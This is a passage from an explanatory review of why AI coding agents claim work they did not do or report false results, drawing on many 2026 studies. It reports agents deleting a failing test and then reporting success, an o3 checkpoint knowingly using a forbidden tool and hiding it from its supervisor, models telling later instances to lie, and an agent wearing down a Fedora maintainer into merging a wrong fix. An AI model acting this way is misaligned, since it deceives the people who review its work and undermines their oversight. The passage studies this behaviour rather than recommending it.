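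A simpler objection is that the models may be bad at judging their own work. One reader of the Redwood Research post asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that cannot assess it accurately. This may be impossible when the goal is vague, such as "improve this design", but it is much easier to determine whether an agent opened a file. If poor self-assessment caused the false claims in OverclaimBench, stronger models should make fewer of them when they leave a review incomplete, but Smyth and colleagues found no such trend within the Claude or the GPT family.

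### Whether agents know their claims are false

Whether an overclaim is also deceptive depends on whether the model internally represents it as false. Smyth and colleagues raise this question in a November 2026 post, *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*. The benchmark runs cannot settle it, because nobody questioned the models afterwards and the definition of an overclaim deliberately ignores intent.

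Sometimes the evidence is in the agent's written reasoning. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a real session in which an agent had to convert a set of tests. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, but then reported that the tests were converted, counted 16 in that file, and marked the item with a tick. Guo and colleagues found similar cases in their logs, including an agent that searched for the dose of a drug, recorded "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The clearest admission comes from the promise experiment, where the late o3 checkpoint wrote "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and then used the forbidden tool without telling the supervisor. Højmark and colleagues picked that transcript as an illustration, so it shows that this can happen, but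 not how often.

OpenAI disclosed further incidents in September 2026, which *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes as six cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that one model invented a citation and that models told later instances of themselves to lie. In 27 cases during training, an unreleased model planted instructions to itself in the summaries that carry a long task forward. An instruction to lie is stronger evidence of deliberate deception than a false report is, because the instruction makes little sense unless the model represents something as worth hiding.

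Follow-up questions give weaker evidence. Greenblatt found that when he asked "did you complete the full instructions?", the model typically admitted at once that it had not. He takes this as a sign that it may have known "at some level". But the question prompts the model to compare the instructions with the record, which it may not have done while writing the report. It also suggests the expected answer. In another case, a model stopped early, citing "time constraints" that did not exist, and when challenged agreed that it had been looking for an excuse. Greenblatt gives that confession little weight, and thinks another AI reading the transcript would be about as informative.

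Measurements of a model's internals could in principle settle the matter without relying on what the model writes. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring found signs of grader awareness inside Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Written reasoning can therefore leave out a relevant consideration, but a model that is aware of a grader does not necessarily know that a claim is false.

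*AgentDecept* (2026) tested nine models for deception on 477 tasks that added some form of pressure, each paired with a matched version without it. Deceptive reports, which included claims of completion after a failed run, were concentrated in tasks with orders from an authority or with corrupted tools and files. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognise the deceptive runs. The probes could distinguish these from honest runs to some extent, but missed many of them when the researchers allowed very few false alarms.

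## How partial or outdated information leads to wrong results

Even without an incentive to look successful, an agent can give a wrong answer because its information is incomplete or out of date. It may never fetch a fact it needs, receive only part of it, overlook it among everything else in the context window, or rely on a false note from its own earlier work. The wrong answer may look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. An instruction to look things up may help an agent that never opened a file, but not one that opened it and ignored what it found.

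### Facts that agents never fetch or overlook

*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that place orders, delete files or make other changes without the information they need. In its main example, a user asks a shopping agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The cart already holds three other items from earlier browsing. The agent places the order without checking the cart, so the user gets those three items too.

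The researchers call a failure "incomplete" if the necessary information never entered the agent's context, and "overlooked" if the information was there but the agent's action contradicted it. They classified 30 failed runs by the model GPT-5-mini on each of two benchmarks. AppWorld simulates everyday apps such as email and shopping, and ALFWorld consists of household chores described in text.

| Benchmark | Incomplete | Overlooked | Other causes |
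|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| ALFWorld | 8 | 20 | 2 |

In some of the incomplete cases, the agent found the right note or document but wrote code for a guessed format instead of reading it. In others, it didn't look beyond the tools it already knew. One agent, asked to delete a payment card from several apps, deleted it from one and assumed no other app stored it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents overlook a fact when it appeared many steps earlier or in a long response full of irrelevant fields.

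The figure of 20 "overlooked" cases is probably too high. A script labelled the ALFWorld failures, and it applied the label "overlooked" whenever the agent had seen the right object but failed to pick it up, prepare it or deliver it. An agent that remembered the object but planned badly would also get this label. For AppWorld, a language model labelled each failure with its main cause, which is a matter of judgement when a run has several faults.

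An experiment gives better evidence that missing information caused many of these failures. Jiang and colleagues added a second agent that steps in before each change, looks up missing facts and points the main agent to relevant facts from earlier in the run. With GPT-5-mini, success on AppWorld rose from 63.7% to 78.0% on the ordinary tasks and from 42.0% to 62.6% on the harder ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, success on the harder tasks rose from 73.4% to 84.2%.

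When GPT-5-mini reviewed its planned actions without consulting the apps, success fell slightly, to 60.1% and 40.1%. A prompt to survey the apps before starting work did not help either. It left success on the ordinary tasks at 61.9%, perhaps because the agent gathered the useful facts many steps before it needed them.

### Incomplete data that looks complete

An agent may also request the right information but receive only part of it. The most detailed experiment on this is *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* by Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026). They gave agents 30 multi-step tasks and eight tools for working with files, databases, a local web server and a command line. In each run, they made one tool call go wrong in one of nine ways. Every task had another route to the answer, or the agent could report that the data was unavailable.

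Four models attempted every suitable combination of task and fault three times, for 2,100 runs with a planned fault. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared each final answer with the known correct one. An answer counted as a fabrication if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the agent reported the problem or gave no result.

| Fault | What went wrong | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
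|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial success | The tool returned plausible but incomplete data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | The tool returned corrupted data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | The operating system refused access | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | The tool did not answer in time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | The web server was unavailable | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
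| Login required | The service rejected the request | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program error | The command ended with an error code | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | The file or resource was missing | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Something else was using the database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |
| All faults | | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

These faults differ not only in the data they return but also in which tools they affect and whether they disappear on a second attempt. Kaynar and colleagues therefore ran a further test on 27 tasks, in which the same call failed at the same point and only the returned content varied. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with a message that the data was unavailable. This is strong evidence that the content itself affects how often agents fabricate, but the effect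 varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with the unavailable message, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B fabricated in 37% and 33%.

The researchers call the mechanism silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data the first time it appears, without retrying or flagging a problem, and bases its answer on that data. In one example, an agent had to add up the revenue in a table, but the tool returned only half the rows and no error message. The agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", but the correct total was $48,750.

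The agent read the right table, the call succeeded, the rows were genuine and the addition was correct. Its only mistake was to assume it had all the rows. A reviewer who adds up the rows in the transcript will also get 32,000. To discover that $16,750 is missing, the reviewer needs information from outside that result, such as a separate count of the rows in the table or a total from another system.

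Kaynar and colleagues count this answer as a fabrication, but if the tool gave no sign that rows were missing, it is an ordinary error, as in the invoice example earlier. The researchers also changed the numbers in some web responses, which an agent could not have detected from the response alone. The 38.3% therefore includes both careless agents and agents that received no sign of the fault. But the fault sometimes changed nothing because there was nothing to cut, so the rate was probably higher in runs where the data was actually damaged.

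Agents also fabricated most often when they had hardly retried. For faults that persisted, they fabricated in 20.7% of runs in which they retried a visibly failing call at most once, and in 7.0% of runs with three or more retries. This doesn't show that retrying reduces fabrication, because a truncated result doesn't visibly fail, so runs with partial data fall almost automatically into the low-retry group. When a tool refused access, agents fabricated in 11% to 15% of runs however often they retried. Agents rarely questioned bad data, repeating the call at most once in 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or corrupted data.

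Kaynar and colleagues also ran the agents without letting them write out their reasoning before each action. The fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% with partial data. The share of correct answers barely changed, so the extra fabrications replaced honest failures. The researchers conclude that writing out its reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete.

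By contrast, the small trivia model in the section on definitions made up more answers with reasoning on. This may be because these agents had tool results to examine, while the trivia model could rely only on its training.

In another test, the researchers told agents to report when data was unavailable and never to fabricate a value. This lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall. When the system denied permission, the rate fell from 15% to 6%, but with partial data it went from 38% to 40%. Since the instruction contains no facts about the task, an agent that it stops from fabricating after being denied permission already had the information it needed to be honest. Missing information therefore can't fully explain those fabrications. With partial data, the instruction had no effect because the agent hadn't noticed anything to report. The researchers' monitor, which checked the agents'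 answers, also helped least with partial data.

The overall fabrication rates are a poor guide to current coding agents. Two of the four models are Llama models from 2024, and a third, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025. Those three fabricated in 19% to 26% of all runs, compared with only 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4, the most capable of the four at these tasks. But DeepSeek-V4 still fabricated in 27.2% of runs with partial data. Better models will probably detect more signs of missing data, but if a cut leaves no sign, a model can detect it only by checking the data against something else.

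### False notes from earlier attempts

Some agents write notes for themselves to read later. If a note is wrong, the agent starts its next attempt with false information. Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, studied this in Reflexion, a method in which an agent that fails a task writes a diagnosis, stores it, and reads it before trying again.

In existing logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo attempting 134 ALFWorld tasks, 50 tasks required the agent to write at least one note. In 16 of those 50, the agent had largely stopped learning, since at least half of its later notes were near-copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 notes from these 16 tasks named the object the task was about.

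In one of these tasks, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave. Although the environment restated the correct task at the start of every attempt, the agent followed its notes instead. In another task, the agent kept searching along a route from an earlier layout of the rooms.

The same thing happened with four short programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. One required a search that repeatedly narrows a range of numbers. In all nine of its notes, the agent wrote that its code failed to update the lower and upper bounds, but it never identified which input caused the failure.

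To test whether the notes did harm, Dixit and colleagues erased them before each attempt at the 16 household tasks. The agent then solved, on its first attempt, two tasks that had previously taken it seven and eight attempts. It still couldn't solve the other 14 within ten attempts, so false notes were not its only problem. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how many of these tasks the agent had solved with its notes. The clear evidence that memory did harm therefore comes from two tasks.

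The researchers blame feedback that consists only of "failed", so the agent has to invent a cause. When they used a program to extract the failed actions from the log and put them in the prompt, 86% of notes named the right object, but the agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks. GPT-4o mini, a later model, named the right object in all 142 of its notes without this help, but solved only two of the tasks. This error may therefore be rare in current models, but current agents still write notes and rely on them, most often when they summarise their own work partway through a long run.

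### Long contexts and lost plans

Accuracy falls as the context window fills, but this doesn't necessarily lead to confident false answers. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran four large open models on long research questions. Confident wrong answers were more common in short runs. In long runs, the models mostly gave up or gave an answer while admitting doubts in their reasoning, often well before the window was full. So at least in web search, the failures in long runs were mainly ones a reader could recognise. Some of the decline in accuracy is also due to harder questions, which lead to longer runs.

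The number of steps may matter more than the amount of text. If a task needs all H steps to succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability r, the task succeeds with probability r^H. An agent that gets 95% of steps right will complete a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) found that a curve of this shape fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Shortening the history while keeping the number of steps the same made success fall faster, so the shorter context did not compensate for the lost information. The tasks were artificial and the models included old ones such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so this is weak evidence about current agents.

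Coding agents routinely shorten their conversation history. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, reports that Aider, OpenHands, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI all have a model summarise the conversation once it reaches a certain length. Of the agents studied, only Gemini CLI checks the summary.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, traced how one such compaction affected a real session. A user complained that text copied from a terminal program contained stray line breaks and spaces. The agent, running Qwen3.8-27B, investigated and decided in its written reasoning to intercept the program's own copy function. Compaction removed that reasoning before the agent had written any code. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that "The mouse-selection copy has no hook".

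The researchers restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction and changed only what happened to the history.

| What happened to the history | Runs that kept to the original plan |
|---|---|
| It stayed in full | 15 of 15 |
| The model summarised it, the harness's default | 13 of 35 |
| A program cut it to a short digest (the method in the original session) | 12 of 35 |
| A program removed reasoning and tool results but kept the agent's messages word for word | 24 of 35 |

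In most of the runs where the agent dropped the plan, it did so because it now believed the plan was impossible. The default summariser is never given the agent's reasoning, the only place the agent had stated its decision. In 26 of the 35 default runs, the model wrote in its summary that the copy function was inaccessible. Some agents treated this as their own finding, and one wrote "I confirmed earlier there's no public API".

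For Qwen, the missing decision may have mattered more than the false statement, since the summary's content about the copy function had no clear link to whether the agent kept to its plan. With the newer GPT-6.1 Terra, the agent kept to the plan in none of 20 runs with the default summary and in 14 of 20 with a version of the word-for-word method. These results all come from one session, which the researchers chose because the agent had gone wrong in it, and the most successful compaction method was their own. The results show that compaction can turn a solved problem into a false claim, but not how often this happens.

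### What summaries omit and add

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested compaction on 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts. The researchers stopped each run partway, had one of twelve recent models summarise the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue. The agent then finished only 56.7% of tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

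Compaction did less harm to software tasks than to web searches, because much of the agent's progress was saved in the project's files. Success on software tasks averaged 64.0% when compaction came a quarter of the way through and 86.1% when it came three-quarters of the way through. Web searches became harder to resume as they went on, because the evidence existed only in the conversation.

The test allowed the agent no more steps than the original run had needed, so repeating even a little work could make it fail. The software runs averaged fewer than 9,000 tokens, which would fit easily in a current context window without compaction.

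Omissions seem to be the most common fault. In *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), omissions accounted for about 90% of the failures that compaction caused in two fairly small models. Summaries can also change the task. One agent was supposed to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone, but the summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent did so, and the tests failed. Such errors are hard to spot in the transcript because every later step is consistent with the summary.

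Summaries can also contain plans that nobody asked for. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 667 summaries from AppWorld runs with GPT-5.6 Luna. They checked whether each entry had a source in the tool outputs or the previous summary. Only 3.4% of entries listing exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, lacked a source, compared with 67.7% of entries listing remaining work. A to-do item without a source isn't necessarily wrong, since a sensible plan can follow from the user's request. But after compaction, the agent can't distinguish entries that record facts from the summariser's own ideas.

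In one task, a friend had asked the user for certain film recommendations. The agent's summary reduced this to an instruction to send her the film list, and the agent sent every title in the user's notes, including those she had not asked for. In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry. Of these 29 entries, 22 had no support in the tools' output, and three contradicted it. This is more telling than the number of failures that followed a summary entry, because an agent that relies on its summary also follows it when it succeeds. Automatically deleting entries without a source also raised the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%.

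### Whether missing information explains false claims about the agent's own work

When researchers in these experiments changed what the agent knew, its results changed too, which supports partial information as a cause of wrong results. An agent with half a table cannot give the right total without fetching more data. Missing information is a weaker explanation for an agent's false claims about its own actions, because the agents in Xu and colleagues' study could usually describe their own runs correctly when asked.

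Compaction can remove the record of a run, as it did for the agent that wrote "I confirmed earlier", but agents in OverclaimBench made false claims even with plenty of room in the context window. Agents that lose track of their work should also sometimes report doing less than they did, yet all nine false reports in *AgentSWE* claimed completion. An agent may also overlook a record it still has while writing the report, as agents in *ACCORD* overlooked other facts, but that doesn't explain why agents err towards claiming success.

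A single sentence can contain both kinds of error. In "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", the number is wrong because rows were missing. The words "across all rows" are a separate error, because the agent could have known from its own transcript whether it had checked that the table was complete.

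## How wording and presentation change what an agent asserts

The errors in the previous section arose because the agent's information was missing, damaged or out of date. Changing the wording of a request or the presentation of the evidence can also change what an agent asserts, even when the evidence itself is the same. This is a framing effect.

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, asked 45 models about 20 choices with no right answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. He put each choice both as a neutral question and as a statement ending in "right?". The "right?" version changed the rate of agreement by between −32 and +32 percentage points, depending on the model, and newer models tended to agree less. When he replaced "right?" with "maybe?", all 45 models agreed more often than with the neutral question, by 19.6 points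 on average. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with a user regardless of the facts, is therefore not only deference to confident users. However, "maybe" also makes the statement weaker and easier to accept, which may explain part of the effect.

Framing can affect an agent's work in three ways. The request can contain a false premise, such as a wrong diagnosis of a bug. The evidence can look authoritative without supporting an answer. The agent's role or goal can favour one conclusion, for example when someone asks it to argue for a decision. A false premise tells the agent what the user believes, so it is more than a matter of wording, but it doesn't change the code or test results that show whether the user is right.

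### One failing test, two requests

In this invented example, a server runs a test of the invoicing program from the opening section every hour. In summer, the test fails once a night because one part of the program takes the date from British time and another takes it from universal time, which is an hour behind. Between midnight and 1 a.m. British time, the two parts use different dates. The project contains a log of when each failure occurred.

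An invoice test fails occasionally, and a developer writes to an agent, "Fix the race condition in the invoice test." A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first, and it often causes occasional failures. The agent finds two operations that might overlap and adds code to keep them apart. It runs the test 20 times that afternoon, and the test passes every time, as it would have without the change. The agent then reports, "Fixed the race condition. The test now passes consistently."

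If the developer had written, "Find out why this test sometimes fails," the agent would have had the same code and log but no diagnosis. It would have had more reason to compare the failures, and might have noticed that they all happened in the same hour. It could still have guessed wrong, but a reviewer would have expected evidence for whatever cause it named. In the first request, the developer supplied the diagnosis, so both the agent and the reviewer may treat it as settled.

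Agents also present guesses as causes without such help, as in the unsupported causes that Yang and colleagues found in real work reports. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), a study of programmers debugging with AI, advises them to watch for strong framing such as "the bug must be in the contract" and to consider other explanations. (A contract is a formal statement of what a piece of code must do.)

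### Bug reports that name the wrong cause

*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) directly tests the effect of wrong diagnoses. The researchers took existing benchmark tasks and added to each a plausible but wrong suggestion, written by a model that knew the correct solution. In software tasks, the suggestion pointed to a wrong file, change or cause, with wording such as "I think the issue is in...". The rest of the task stayed the same, so an agent could still solve it by ignoring the suggestion. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved without and with the wrong suggestion. SWE-bench Pro contains longer and harder software tasks than SWE-bench Verified, and Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs.

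| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2 → 68.8 | 53.8 → 37.2 | 67.4 → 36.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0 → 70.8 | 53.8 → 42.8 | 68.5 → 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8 → 71.4 | 61.5 → 63.0 | 67.4 → 53.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0 → 75.5 | 71.0 → 59.5 | 67.9 → 61.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5 → 64.0 | 57.5 → 48.0 | 76.5 → 58.0 |

Fourteen of the 15 scores fell, but agents still solved most of the tasks they could solve without the misleading suggestion, partly because they can test their work and change course. A system instruction to look out for such suggestions helped only partly. The comparison between models is less reliable because the suggestions came from different sources. On Terminal-Bench, for instance, each Gemini model received suggestions it had written itself, while Claude and GPT received suggestions from Gemini 3.5 Flash.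 The scores also measure failed work rather than false statements, so an agent that followed the bad advice and honestly reported that the bug remained would lose just as many points.

Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, tested how right and wrong diagnoses affect models' repairs of 538 short Python programs with bugs. The five models repaired between 74% and 96% of the programs when given the right diagnosis, and between 56% and 85% when given a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's repair rate fell from 90% to 60%, and GPT-5.3 Codex's from 96% to 85%. The three open models repaired fewer programs with a wrong diagnosis than with none.

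In a separate request, the researchers also asked the models whether each wrong diagnosis identified the real cause. The models mostly answered that it did not, although they had followed the same diagnoses when repairing the code. Jaiswal and colleagues call this "Blind Obedience" and conclude that a model's judgement of an instruction does not affect the code it writes. However, the separate request prompted the models to check the diagnosis by offering "incorrect" as one of two possible answers, and the repair request had no such prompt. The wrong diagnoses also told the models exactly what to change, and the researchers had switched reasoning off or set it low. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that models follow wrong diagnoses than that they believe them.

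Parikh's study comes closer to measuring what agents assert. He gave coding agents small projects in which the user insists on something that the project's own documentation contradicts. He then counted how often the agent went along without mentioning the contradiction. Each combination of model and harness produced six replies. These are the combinations at the two extremes, plus Gemini 3.5 Flash in a second harness:

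| Model or product | Harness | Went along silently |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Its own | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenCode | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | OpenCode | 0 of 6 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini CLI | 3 of 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | OpenCode | 6 of 6 |
| Codex CLI | Its own | 6 of 6 |

Six replies are too few to estimate a precise rate. An agent that silently goes along with the user 30% of the time would still never do so in about 12% of six-reply tests (0.7⁶). But the difference between none and all six is too large to attribute to chance alone. The agent's mistake is leaving out a contradiction the user would want to know about. Following the user can still be correct, because the user might be right and the documentation out of date.

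A bug report can also be wrong because somebody has already fixed the bug. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) examines how agents handle such reports. The behaviours it tracks include making edits that change nothing and fixing a similar problem that nobody reported. An agent could present either to a reviewer as a fix for the reported bug.

A request can imply something false even if it doesn't diagnose a problem. For example, "Refactor this further" implies that the code still needs restructuring. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated developer ask Codex and Claude Code to refactor 60 small Java programs ten times each. Most of the improvement in code quality came in the first round, but the agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 rounds. The simulated developer was deliberately demanding, and a real user who asks ten times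 may simply want more changes, but some agents contradicted themselves by declaring the work complete and then editing the code again.

### Evidence that looks authoritative

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) tested whether a professional-looking display makes models answer questions nobody can answer. He asked twelve models whether an asset's price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. The 40 cases were split evenly between rises and falls, and all came after the models' training data ended. A model could give a probability, search the web for information up to the date of the question, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal treats declining as the right response and counts any probability as a commitment.

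The models committed in 6.5% of cases when given only the question, 14.8% with two past prices, and 54.0% with a full panel of market indicators. In a separate test with seven models, commitment rose from 0% with no indicators to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

The panel might have contained information that justified an answer, so Aggarwal ran another experiment on 24 combinations of asset and date. He replaced true figures with figures for the same asset from another date, and kept the panel consistent so that a model could not detect the switch. In the last version, every figure was false for the date shown.

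| What the models saw | Commitment, all twelve models | Commitment, three Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| A short panel with a few true figures | 24.5% | 1.4% |
| A full panel of true figures | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| A full panel with six false indicators | 38.3% | 51.4% |
| A full panel in which every figure was false | 36.8% | 40.3% |

The entirely false panel raised commitment about as much as the true one. This is only limited evidence of carelessness, because the models couldn't tell that the figures were false, and even a careful reader who trusted such panels would have reacted to both in the same way. The more serious problem is that both panels raised commitment even though neither could settle the question.

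Other controls rule out several innocent explanations:

- **A panel for the wrong asset.** When the panel visibly belonged to a different asset, commitment fell to 3.5%. A block of numbers is therefore not enough on its own, and the models do notice an obvious mismatch.
- **Questions the panel can answer.** In a related experiment on cryptocurrency prices, sports and weather, Aggarwal asked questions such as whether a certain indicator was above 42.6. The models answered 859 of these and made one mistake, so they could read the panels.
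- **Judging the question first.** When he told the models to decide whether the outcome was predictable before acting, they classified 90% of the full-panel cases as unpredictable and almost never committed on those. Total commitment fell from 54.0% to 10.2%, so the models could make the necessary judgement.
- **An instruction of similar length.** Telling the models to be "thorough and diligent" lowered commitment only to 47.6%, so the improvement did not come from extra instructions in general.

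The word "commitment" makes the answers sound bolder than they were. If only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% count, commitment with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. Many of the models were in effect answering "about even", which is reasonable when the outcome is a coin toss. Their answers still scored slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.281, compared with 0.250 for always answering 50%.

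The averages also hide large differences between models. In the experiment with false figures, the three Claude models account for most of the effect. Both OpenAI models and Google's Gemma committed in at least 88% of cases, whatever they were shown. Four other models never committed, although one of them mostly gave replies that the scoring program couldn't read. These patterns changed with the questions. Claude Opus 4.8 committed on 12.5% of the true full panels in this experiment but on 86.1% of the unpredictable cryptocurrency, sports and weather questions, while Claude Haiku 4.5's rate fell from 45.8% to zero.

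Training can reduce the effect. After Aggarwal trained a small model on 540 artificial cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers, the model committed to an answer on none of the 40 original market cases and still answered questions that the panel could settle. But when the required answer format left no room for reasoning, the model often failed to decline unpredictable questions properly, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell to between 46% and 78%, depending on the training run.

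None of these tests involved code, but software agents also read dashboards, logs and monitoring data. A chart of server load next to the question "Why did the site go down?" could encourage an agent to name a cause even when the chart doesn't show one.

### Roles and goals that favour a conclusion

There is less evidence about the effect of roles and goals. In 2026 an independent tester who works in procurement described a pattern called "goal-oriented factual inversion" on an online forum. In the main example, a model read a contract and correctly explained that one section gave certain rights to the user's company. The tester then posed as a chief executive under pressure to secure funding and asked for a board memo recommending a revised contract without the clauses that protected the company's revenue. In the memo, the model attributed the rights to the other party and presented the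 revision as favourable.

In another example, a model warned that combining the blood thinner warfarin with the painkiller naproxen was dangerous. When the tester then took the role of a documentation specialist and asked for the patient's records, the model wrote a formal justification for prescribing the two drugs together.

The tester argues this is neither hallucination nor sycophancy, because the model had already stated the facts correctly and nobody had told it they were wrong. Under the three questions in the definitions section, the contract memo would count as a confabulation that the agent's own record contradicts. An agent asked for a recommendation may argue one side, but it should not reverse who holds the rights.

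This report by one person is suggestive, but it covers only four models and two documented situations, both invented, and doesn't measure how often this happens. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the role, which would require asking for the same memo many times with and without the pressure and the executive. The banking-agent experiment described earlier is somewhat better evidence that a role can produce false statements, but its rules also blocked honest replies.

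### When an agent should believe the request

Giving weight to a user's diagnosis can be reasonable rather than sycophantic, because people who report bugs have usually seen something the agent hasn't. In *SWE-sweep* (2026), agents had to find and fix bugs in whole projects. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed at most about 3% without bug reports and 75.3% when the prompt included information from the original reports. Much of that information would have described symptoms, such as error messages, which are more reliable than a user's theory of the cause. But in the experiment by Jaiswal and colleagues, models also repaired more programs with a correct diagnosis than with none.

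Even a flawed guide can be better than none. *Beyond Blind Following* (Fu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with guides that were incomplete, incorrect, vague or out of date. In a navigation task, GPT-4.1 mini reached its destination 85% of the time with a perfect guide, 72% with an incorrect one and 30% with none. In a dungeon game, however, it succeeded 12% of the time with an incorrect guide and 16% with none. Some agents also noticed a problem and followed the guide anyway. One found that the farm's corn wasn't ripe and saw corn in the shop, but didn't buy it because the guide specified the farm.

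Warning agents that their guidance might be flawed had mixed results. In one cooking task, the warning raised success from 48% to 60% when ingredients were missing, but lowered it from 65% to 58% when the recipe was perfect, because agents began to doubt correct instructions. The models are old, and Fu and colleagues measured success rather than truthful reporting, but their results still show that general suspicion can hurt performance.

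A calculation shows how far the developer's word should count in the failing-test example. Suppose that 40% of occasional test failures are race conditions. Suppose also that developers blame a race condition in 80% of the cases where there is one and in 20% of the cases where there isn't. When a developer blames one, the probability that the developer is right is

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 73%.

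The agent should therefore look for a race condition first. But that diagnosis would be wrong about one time in four, so the agent shouldn't report it as a finding without checking. A better report would be "I added a lock in case this is a race condition, but I have not reproduced the failure." This follows the developer's suggestion without adding an unsupported claim.

The same reasoning doesn't excuse the answers in Aggarwal's experiment, because no panel of past prices, true or false, could make these outcomes predictable, whereas a bug report can make one cause more likely than another. It also doesn't excuse agents that silently accept a claim the documentation contradicts, because they have evidence on both sides and report only one side.

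The wording of a request can also make agents more honest. Aggarwal's instruction to judge the question first had this effect, as did the previous section's instruction never to fabricate a value, though only for some tool faults. But agents can confabulate without loaded wording, since they also overclaimed under the neutral prompts in OverclaimBench. An agent asked to "find out why this fails" may therefore avoid the false race condition and still report a test run that never happened.

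## Why human reviewers accept plausible errors

A person usually approves an agent's change before it enters the product, so a reviewer could still stop most of the errors described so far. In late 2025, one reviewer found a wrong fix convincing but caught the error when he ran the program. In 2026, a maintainer merged a wrong fix into the installer of a Linux operating system.

### Two plausible fixes

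*Can chatbots craft correct code?*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in December 2025, describes a crash in Vendetect, a program that finds code copied from one software project into another. When Vendetect crashed for one developer, it printed a stack trace, a list of the functions running at the time, and the developer asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a recursive function, one that calls itself. This was reasonable, because a Python program fails if a function calls itself too many times. Claude filed a detailed bug report and a long pull request that replaced the recursion with a loop.

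Vendetect's author reviewed the pull request. He had written the function months earlier, and Claude's explanation seemed plausible to him. The crash also disappeared when he ran the new code, but Vendetect's output was now empty and its unit tests failed. He went back to the old code and found the real cause after minutes of debugging. The recursive function worked correctly, but the developer's project contained two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, and macOS treats such names as identical by default. The version-control program Git stopped with an error, which Vendetect printed along with the stack trace.

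The other case concerns Anaconda, the installer for the Linux-based operating system Fedora. According to *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), by Joe Brockmeier of the news site LWN, an agent submitted a pull request and claimed it fixed a bug that made installation fail. The patch actually preserved an option for the kernel, the core of the operating system, that seemed unrelated to the bug. When a maintainer objected, the agent kept replying with justifications. Adam Williamson of Fedora's quality assurance team wrote that these replies "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

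Williamson warned other developers in late May 2026, and the Anaconda team reverted the change. Two related pull requests had already been released in Anaconda 45.5, according to Borisov's *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns*. The owner of the Fedora account involved said his credentials had been compromised. Nobody has established who ran the agent or what instructions it had, so the case is evidence about review, not about why agents produce wrong fixes.

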